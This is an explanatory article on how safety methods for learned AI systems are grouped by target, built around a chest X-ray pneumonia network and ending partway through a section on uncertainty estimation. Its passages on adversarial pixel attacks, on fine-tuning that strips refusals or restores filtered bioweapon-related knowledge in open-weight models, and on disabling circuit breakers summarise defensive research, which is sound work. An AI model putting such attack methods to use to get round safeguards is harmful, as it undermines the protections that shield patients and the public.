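# How safety methods for data-driven AI are classified by what they target

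## Learned systems, how they fail, and three groups of safety methods

Data-driven AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Image recognition, speech transcription and chatbots all work this way, and hospitals and carmakers now use such systems where a mistake can injure someone. A learned system can be accurate for months and then err badly when it meets a kind of input its examples did not cover, and nobody can find the fault by reading the code. Engineers have developed many safety methods for these systems, which can be classified by what each method acts on. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) sorts the recent methods into three groups: those that help people understand what a system can and cannot do, those that detect and reject inputs unlike the training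 data, and those that make a system robust and its decisions interpretable. It lists these alongside the older practice of improving the system's data and design.

### Learning without a specification

The running example is a network that one hospital trains to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. *CheXNet* (2017) reported that a network of this kind detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists.

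Each training example pairs an image, *x*, with a label, *y*, which records whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. The network is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and it turns the pixels of an image into a score between 0 and 1. A second formula, the loss, measures how far the score is from the label. An optimisation procedure then changes each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images several times. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, trained a network of the CheXNet type in this way. They started with a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 78,468 chest X-rays, going through the set eight times. They used another 11,219 X-rays to choose the best version and kept 22,433 for testing.

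No one in this process writes down what pneumonia looks like. That is a serious gap for most safety engineering. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements, depends on a specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines as a precise, mathematical statement of what the system should do. A specification for a program that sorts numbers is easy to write. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. This covers every possible list, and an engineer can check the program against it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, doubt that perception tasks such as recognizing pedestrians can have a complete specification. Rules only partly capture a human category like "pedestrian", and the rest has to come from examples, which is why developers turned to learning.

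Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot serve as a specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set is always incomplete and may not represent the inputs that the system will receive. Dangerous cases tend to be rare, so the training set may contain few of them. A good fit to the training examples also does not count as verification, because training forces that fit. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, recommends, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. By this weighted count, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply without a specification, even if people can read the model. If there is a specification but people cannot read the model, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification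 methods do.

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that what a model learned may differ from the designer's objective, and that there is no document people could use to notice the difference.

### Three types of error

The training distribution is the source of the training examples: in the running example, one hospital's patients, X-ray machines and diagnosing physicians over some period. Call it *D*, and write *h* for the trained network, treated as a function that takes an image and answers yes or no. Its expected error is

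$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,h(x)\neq y\,] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}_{h(x)\neq y}\big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so *R(h)* is the chance that the network gets a new case from the same source wrong. Mohseni and colleagues call this the *generalisation error*. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows *D* in full. Developers estimate it from the share of mistakes the network makes on images held back from training. If a network got 1,122 of 22,433 test images wrong, the estimate would be 5%.

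The formula treats a missed case of pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. If one patient in a thousand has pneumonia, a network that never flags anybody has an expected error of 0.1% and is useless. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if nothing in the hospital changes.

*Distributional error* is the increase in error when the system is given cases from a source other than *D*. A network that errs on 5% of images at its home hospital and 12% at a second one has a distributional error of seven percentage points. *Adversarial error* is a wrong answer that someone causes by deliberately altering an input without changing its meaning.

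### How the X-ray network goes wrong

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. The patients are the same, but the images have a different contrast and resolution. This is usually called *covariate shift*. The distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, while the probability of each label given the input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

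Covariate shift is best taken as a simplified description of a change of scanner. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy and a new scanner as a change in that measurement. They call this change acquisition shift, match it to what machine-learning researchers call domain shift, and distinguish it from covariate shift. If the new scanner shows healthy tissue in the same grey that the old one used for a faint infection, the same pixels now imply a different diagnosis, so *p(y|x)* has changed too.

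Breast screening shows how large the effect can be. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compared three AI systems on images from Philips and GE machines, and all three performed better on the Philips images. Setting the alarm threshold on GE images and applying it to Philips images raised the systems' false positive rates by 442%, 63% and 436%. Setting it on Philips images and applying it to GE images reduced cancer detection by 30%, 13% and 33%. The women screened were similar across sites in age, breast density and cancer rate, so differences between patients are unlikely to be the main cause.

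A change of season can cause *label shift*, in which the prevalence of a disease, *p(y)*, changes but its appearance, *p(x|y)*, does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia network trained in August, when 0.1% of the patients in the training set have the disease. The network flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

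Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true January rate in such a case exceeds 5%, because the network still tends to label unclear cases "healthy". To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in August the network caught 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 0.04% of other patients, which together make up the 0.1%. If those two rates still hold in January, a flag rate of 5% implies a true prevalence of about 8.3%. If a hazy patch is twenty times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, a patient with the patch had a 2% chance of pneumonia in August but has a 64% chance in January, and a network trained on August data will not have adjusted for this. The correction needs only unlabelled January images and the August error rates, not new diagnoses, but it depends entirely on the assumption that *p(x|y)* has stayed fixed. Lipton and colleagues point out that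 the task is impossible without some assumption about what has changed.

The link between image and diagnosis can also change, which is called *concept shift*. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain patchy opacities that physicians might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A developer cannot foresee this change from old labels.

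A knee X-ray can reach the lung network by mistake. Wollek and colleagues describe how this happens when a patient has several body parts imaged and a member of staff mixes up the tags. The knee X-ray is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, one that the training distribution would never or hardly ever produce. Shift is a property of a whole stream of cases, whereas a single image can be OOD while everything else in the hospital stays the same. The network has no output for "this is not a chest" and may report lung disease with high confidence. In Wollek and colleagues' tests, the ordinary chest X-ray classifier scored 0.5 at separating chests from other images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The error can also harm other patients, because a false alarm about a knee may push someone with a collapsed lung down the queue.

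An image of a knee is an OOD input that is easy to recognise, at least for a person. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also includes images that staff prepared wrongly, such as a side view sent to a network trained only on frontal views, and correctly taken images of a disease absent from the training data. It counts a change of acquisition protocol as wrong preparation, so OOD inputs and covariate shift overlap, and the new scanner could count as both.

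In an adversarial attack, someone changes the pixels of an ordinary chest X-ray by amounts too small for a radiologist to see, choosing the changes so that the network's answer flips. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) demonstrated this on classifiers modelled on leading clinical systems, including one for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The attacks worked with access to the target network's internals, and also without it, using images altered on a separate network of the same design. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites comparisons in which chest X-ray networks remained partly vulnerable even after training on adversarial examples.

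The last failure, shortcut learning, is present from the first day. The hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. Pneumonia is common among these patients, so the mark predicts pneumonia, and the network may learn to rely on the mark instead of the lungs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines *shortcuts* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. The test images come from the same hospital and carry the same mark, so the estimated generalisation error is low. The fault becomes distributional error when the network moves to a hospital that prints the mark on every image or on none.

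### The three groups

Könighofer and colleagues describe classical approaches to safety as improving the training data, removing biases, and improving the architecture, parameters and hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training). They say more recent work considers safety at the level of the whole system, and they sort this work roughly into three clusters.

The first group of methods is *understanding the AI system*. Real training data are imperfect, so some of the network's answers are uncertain, and these methods estimate how uncertain. The survey lists Bayesian methods, which work with probabilities over possible models instead of a single model; Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network on the same image many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary; and deep ensembles, which compare the answers of several separately trained networks.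 Könighofer and colleagues argue that the estimates are still unreliable because a perfect one would need infinite data.

*Outlier detection* methods try to recognise an out-of-distribution (OOD) input before the network processes it, or to account for such inputs within the network. Some train a separate classifier or outlier detector. Others check for neuron activity outside the range that occurred in training, rescale the network's confidence scores, or refer doubtful cases to a person. The survey separates this group from uncertainty estimation because an OOD input sometimes produces widely varying answers, which an uncertainty estimate would reveal, but can also produce answers that hardly vary. Outlier detection often requires extra data or domain knowledge, which some applications lack.

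*Robust and interpretable AI* combines two aims. Robustness methods try to keep the network's answers correct on unfamiliar or disturbed inputs. They include transfer learning (starting from a network that has learned another task), regularisation (limiting how closely the network fits its training examples), data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), and verification of the network's robustness. Könighofer and colleagues concede that no automated procedure can tell whether a system is general enough to avoid unsafe outputs. Interpretability methods make the network's decisions traceable, so that a radiologist can check whether it had a defensible reason for its flag.

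In the 2022 survey, the "understanding" group contains estimates of uncertainty, while interpretability sits in the third group. Many readers will instead take "understanding" to mean looking inside the network to see how it computes its answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes close to that sense in its own overview of AI safety, where the category of "assurance" concerns whether human operators can analyse and understand a system. The two senses differ considerably, since an ensemble can show that the pneumonia network's prediction for an image is uncertain without showing why. Both matter for safety and need separate treatment, starting with estimates of uncertainty and then turning to the internal computation.

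The survey by Könighofer and colleagues is mainly about runtime enforcement, in which a separate component checks a system's actions against a formal specification and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. They drew up the three groups of methods as a contrast to this approach. These methods make safe behaviour more likely, but Könighofer and colleagues judge that they provide neither strict nor probabilistic guarantees. Like testing, the methods can often reveal failures without proving that none remain. A rough sorting was enough to draw this contrast, and the survey gives no principle for dividing the groups.

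One way to classify safety methods is by their *target*. A method's target is what it acts on or informs people about: the data, the architecture, the trained model, the incoming input or the decision. In the hospital example, the targets are as follows.

| Target | Example for the X-ray network | Place in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect images from the second scanner | Classical approaches |
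| Architecture | Change the network's design or training settings | Classical approaches |
| Trained model | Measure how unsure the network is about an image | Understanding |
| Incoming input | Reject the knee before the network scores it | Outlier detection |
| Decision | Show the radiologist which region led to the flag | Robust and interpretable AI |

A method's group does not always match what it targets. Data augmentation, such as adding artificially darkened copies of old X-rays, changes the data just as collecting new X-rays does. The survey nevertheless places it under robustness, apparently because of its purpose.

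## Fixing the training data and the network design

The classical way to make a learned system safer is to improve what goes into it, meaning the examples and the network itself. Training searches through the functions that a network of a given design can compute and looks for the one that best fits the examples. If *S* is the training set of *n* labelled images, *H* the set of functions that the design allows, and ℓ the loss on a single image, training looks for

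$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

A data fix changes *S*, the data the network learns from, while an architecture fix changes *H*, the set of functions the network can represent. For example, a hospital makes a data fix when it pays a radiologist to correct wrong diagnoses in its training set, and an architecture fix when it switches to a network that takes in larger images. Most of the training settings that Könighofer and colleagues list beside these fixes, such as the optimisation step size, do not change *S* or *H* and only affect which function the search finds.

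### Correcting wrong labels

Even widely used datasets contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten popular image, text and audio datasets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. It was 5.83%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images, for ImageNet, a photograph collection on which many vision networks are first trained.

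Nobody can check 50 million sketches by hand, so Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning to decide which examples people should look at. A network first predicts a label for every example, under an arrangement that keeps it from training on the examples it is about to judge. The method then compares these predictions with the given labels across the whole dataset and estimates how often an example of one class carries the label of another. If ỹ is the given label and *y\** the true one, the estimated share of wrong labels is

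$$\rho=1-\sum_i \hat p(\tilde y=i,\;y^*=i)$$

The method flags the ρ·*n* examples with the lowest margins as the most suspicious. An example's margin is the probability the network assigns to the given label minus the highest probability it assigns to any other label. An X-ray labelled "healthy" that the network rates as 10% healthy and 90% pneumonia has a margin of −0.8 and would rank among the most suspicious.

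Five paid workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. On average, only 51% of the flagged examples turned out to be errors, so letting the program relabel everything it flagged would spoil almost as many labels as it fixed. Some confirmed errors also have no clear replacement label. For ImageNet, a majority of workers agreed on the program's suggested label for 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors. For the rest, they saw both the originally labeled object and the suggested one, saw neither, or disagreed with each other. The 3.3% average is a lower bound because nobody checked the examples that the program did not flag.

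Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Medical labels can break this assumption. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the software marked an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other hospitals in the study applied. A network trained at Mount Sinai would learn this looser standard, so its predictions would mostly agree with the labels, and confident learning would probably flag few of the labels as wrong.

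### Rare cases and shortcuts

A network can reach a low average loss while doing badly on rare cases, because those cases contribute little to the average. Developers can rebalance the training set by collecting more rare cases, showing the existing ones more often, or giving their loss a larger weight. Only collecting more cases adds information, since the other two methods reuse the same examples.

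Rebalancing also distorts the network's scores. If half of the training images show pneumonia, the network learns to give a score of 95% to the patient with the hazy patch, whose chance of pneumonia in August was 2%. Developers therefore have to adjust the scores for the real prevalence before a physician can read them as probabilities.

A subtler imbalance arises when a developer pools images from several hospitals and one has a much higher rate of the disease. Zech and colleagues studied this with 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They rebuilt the CheXNet design and trained it on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They measured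 performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so a perfect network has an AUC of 1 and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

The NIH network scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at NIH. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained. The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients there, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

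A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients only by which hospital they came from gets an AUC of 0.861 on the same test, so the score of 0.931 does not show that collecting more data solved the problem. At these prevalences, roughly 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and the rule ranks all of these correctly. Another 25% or so are pairs from the same hospital, where the rule has to guess and gets half right. Together this comes to about 0.86.

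A network can use the same rule because it can detect where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The token plays the same role as the printed mark in the running example.

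To see how much the uneven prevalence mattered, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
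| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network gained nothing from recognising the hospital, and its score held up in Indiana. A developer who tested only on the training hospitals would rank the balanced network last of the five, but it scored highest outside them. The evidence that balancing improves outside performance is thin, because the Indiana set contains only 39 cases of pneumonia. The balanced network's 95% confidence interval there (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps that of the most unbalanced network (0.552 to 0.730). The evidence that unbalanced data inflates scores on the training hospitals is much stronger.

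A developer could also edit the images to remove the shortcut, but blanking out the corner with the token would not have been enough here. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, in NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or compression probably leave traces across the whole image.

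The alternative is to leave the images as they are and penalise the network for using the shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for view position, which is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Front-to-back images often come from portable machines, which tend to be used for sicker patients. In the usual version of this technique, a second network is trained to predict the view from the first network's output, and the first network's loss rises when the prediction is correct. The pneumonia classifier did better on images from an outside hospital than both a standard network and earlier methods of handling such confounders. However, developers can only penalise a shortcut that they have identified and recorded for every training image.

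### Filtering the text that language models learn from

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. Unlike the X-ray network, they can learn something dangerous from accurate data, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Developers can train a finished model to refuse questions about such topics. But if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its learned numbers, users can remove the refusals through further training, called fine-tuning. Filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and is meant to keep the model from learning the information at all.

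O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built and tested a filter for biological threats. It works as follows:

1. The developers choose a body of text that represents the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents associated with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself.
2. A language model extracts key terms from these documents to form a blocklist.
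3. A program searches the whole training collection for the terms. It keeps every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents.
4. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 example documents, scores the remaining documents by content, so that an ordinary biology text has a chance to stay.
5. The developers discard the documents that score above a threshold and train the model from scratch on the rest.

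Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, where it reduced the share of discarded documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

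The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the biology questions, they scored close to chance when the test did not show the possible answers. Hiding the answers matters because always choosing the longest one gets 46% right on the original multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

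Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the prompt contained the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help. A more basic limitation is that the tests measure factual knowledge, not how much a filtered model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

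Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it removes is hazardous. Part of the difficulty is that a long, useful document can contain a single dangerous paragraph.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens remain as context but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. For the largest model, replacing the tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with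 about 30 for filtering whole documents. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and about as well as unfiltered models on subjects far from medicine, with a slight loss in biology.

Rathi and Radford found that a model without medical knowledge can still learn to recognise the medical questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the placeholder version refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If they are right, it could not be trained to treat two filtered subjects differently, and in their tests the filtered models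 were indeed poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

The two studies disagree on how much protection document filtering offers against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that it outperformed safeguards added later by more than ten to one. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, recovering the lost knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's representation of a subject. With placeholders it took 13 times as many. The studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery, so the ten-to-one figure may not apply to filtering in general.

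In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as after filtering alone.

Safety researchers broadly regard curation of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model, but they do not yet know which kinds of capability it works for. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left certain viral data out of training, although nobody had tested how easily fine-tuning could restore the missing capability.

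### Changing the network

Architecture fixes start with capacity, the range of functions that a network can represent. A network with too few parameters cannot capture the difference between pneumonia and an old scar. A network with more parameters can also fit regularities that the developer does not want, including systematic labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. On mislabelled images, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones and the corrected label less often. ResNet-50 still scored higher on the whole benchmark, even with corrected labels. But if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%, ResNet-18 would become the better choice, and a hospital that had not corrected its test labels could not detect this.

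The network's design also determines how much image detail it receives. Many X-ray networks, including the one Zech and colleagues tested, use designs from photograph recognition and shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Zech and colleagues warn that this erases findings a radiologist would use and can make the network rely more on confounders. More training images would not help, because they would lose the same detail.

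Another architecture fix limits how fast the output can change when the input changes. For a network *f* and two images *x* and *x′*, the aim is a known constant *L* such that

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,\qquad L\le L_1L_2\cdots L_k$$

The first inequality limits the change in the score to *L* times the distance between the images. The second multiplies the limits of the *k* layers, so ten layers that can each double a difference could together magnify it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a limit of 1 cannot magnify it. Developers enforce the limit by rescaling each layer's parameters during training.

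Suppose the X-ray network has *L* = 1, gives an image a score of 0.9, and raises an alarm above 0.5. No change of size below 0.4 can cancel the alarm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one grey level out of 256 is a change of size 0.88. No radiologist could see this change, but *L* would have to be about 0.45 to guarantee that it cannot cancel the alarm. Early pneumonia may also change the image only a little, so a network with a strict limit may be unable to respond to it. The limit also does not ensure that the original score was right, and a new scanner usually changes an image by far more than 0.4.

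A third option is to give the network a second output that reports its confidence. Könighofer and colleagues list built-in confidence under outlier detection, although it is a change to the network's design. In one such design, the network can pay for a hint during training. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the correct answer and *c* its confidence, between 0 and 1. The training procedure moves the answer towards the correct one by an amount that depends on *c*, and charges a fee for doing so:

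$$\text{loss}=-\log\big(c\,p+(1-c)\big)-\lambda\log c$$

With λ = 0.5, an image with *p* = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 at full confidence and 0.63 at *c* = 0.5, so lowering *c* reduces the loss. An easy image with *p* = 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 at full confidence and 0.37 at *c* = 0.5. The network therefore learns to lower *c* on images that are hard for it. After training, it receives no more hints, and the hospital can send images with a low *c* to a radiologist. The weakness is that the network learns *c* from the same images as everything else, so a knee X-ray may well receive a high *c*.

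### Confining unwanted knowledge to removable parameters

Some training methods use labels on the data to shape the inside of the network. Normally, every training example adjusts parameters throughout the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply these adjustments by a mask that depends on the example's label, so that examples of the unwanted subject mainly adjust a reserved region and ordinary examples adjust the other parameters. After training, the developers delete the reserved region, which should remove the unwanted knowledge.

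Gradient routing may have an advantage over filtering the data when some dangerous documents are unlabelled, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they directed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a language model. Related words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same dimension, although nobody had labelled them. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole network learns from it, whereas with gradient routing, much of that learning may still end up in the region that the developers will delete.

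Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking and measured how well this works. For a labelled example *z*, training updates the parameters θ by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m_z\odot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

where η is the step size, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the mask *m_z* is 1 for parameters that the example may change and 0 for the others. Clearly unwanted examples may change only the reserved parameters. For examples that are clearly harmless, the procedure switches the reserved parameters off, so that the network learns to work without them. Examples with uncertain labels train the whole network as usual.

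In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the unlabelled text would have had its full effect.

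The second test removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After masking, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering, which also discards articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, required the same 92 million. Masking kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept because the models are orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones and the tests measure how well they predict text instead of dangerous abilities.

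*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. It added one small module per subject to each layer, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text labelled with one of these subjects trained only the matching module and the shared parts of the network. The procedure also switched on and trained one randomly chosen module on about a fifth of the batches of general text, so that the model's general performance would not depend on which modules were active. A developer can then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Filtering would require a separately trained model for each combination of subjects. In a setting with five combinations, the modular method needed a fifth of the training compute, and its results were close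 to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The fine-tuning attack in these tests used only about 0.5 million tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so the removal has not yet been tested against a comparably strong attack.

Selective gradient masking controls which examples may alter which parameters. By the definitions at the start of this section, it is neither a pure data fix nor a pure architecture fix, because the training set *S* keeps all its text and the network can compute the same functions as before. The method needs both labels and a reserved region of the network, since labels alone would remove nothing, and without them nothing would direct biology knowledge into that region. The modular method is closer to an architecture fix, because it adds parts to the network. Both methods also depend on deleting or switching off parameters in the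 trained model.

### Missing cases and hidden subgroups

A dataset will lack some cases however carefully a developer cleans, balances or filters it. If a particular presentation of pneumonia occurs in one X-ray in 100,000, a training set of 78,468 images, the size Wollek and colleagues used, has a 46% chance of containing no example of it. With ten such presentations, all independent and equally rare, the chance that at least one is missing is 99.8%. Data augmentation and adversarial training add altered images, but only with variations the developers have thought of.

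The average error rate can also improve while the system gets worse for one group. Suppose a network errs on 5% of all patients, and the rate is the same for the tenth of patients who have portable X-rays. After a data fix, the error rate falls to 4% for the majority and rises to 9% for the portable group, who are the sickest patients. The overall rate improves to 4.5%, even though the rate for the sickest patients has almost doubled.

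The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both hospitals had a misleading overall score. Its AUC was 0.931 on the combined test, but 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. Adding the Mount Sinai images to the training set brought no measurable benefit for the NIH patients, since the network trained on NIH images alone scored 0.750.

Developers can report results separately for each group, but only for groups they know about. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% of portable X-rays compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. A network could tell the two departments apart without a mistake, and Zech and colleagues found the reason only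 afterwards, when they looked at the images by hand.

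## Estimating what a model does not know

A hospital that cannot collect every kind of case in advance can still try to estimate which of the network's answers are doubtful and have a radiologist check those. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Enough data would remove epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

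Suppose a faint patch on a chest X-ray could be early pneumonia or an old scar, and half of the patients with such an image have pneumonia. The network's uncertainty about these patients is aleatoric, because training on another million chest X-rays would not reduce it, although a CT scan might. If the network learned only from adults and the image shows a child, much of the uncertainty is epistemic, and training on a few thousand X-rays of children would reduce it. Kendall and Gal argue that large image collections already remove most epistemic uncertainty, so developers often gain more from modelling the aleatoric kind. But they point out that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

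### Why the network's score is not enough

The network's score comes from its last layer, which produces a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, this reduces to 1/(1+*e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is the difference between the two logits. People often read the result as the model's confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, call this an error, because a model can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. They sketch a simple classifier that assigns a probability of 1 to a point far from all its training data.

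This can happen because training corrects the score only on the training images. Suppose *z* rises with the whiteness of the area where the lungs should be, and reaches 2 for the clearest pneumonia in the training set, which gives a score of 0.88. A knee X-ray has solid bone there and might be five times as white on the same scale. If *z* keeps rising in proportion to whiteness, it reaches 10 for the knee, which gives a score of 0.99995, higher than for any pneumonia image in the training set.

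### Comparing many networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of learned parameters with a probability distribution over all possible sets. Developers start with a prior, *p(θ)*, which states how plausible each set of parameters θ is before training. Bayes' rule then updates it with the training set *S*, and the prediction for a new image averages over every set of parameters, weighted by its plausibility:

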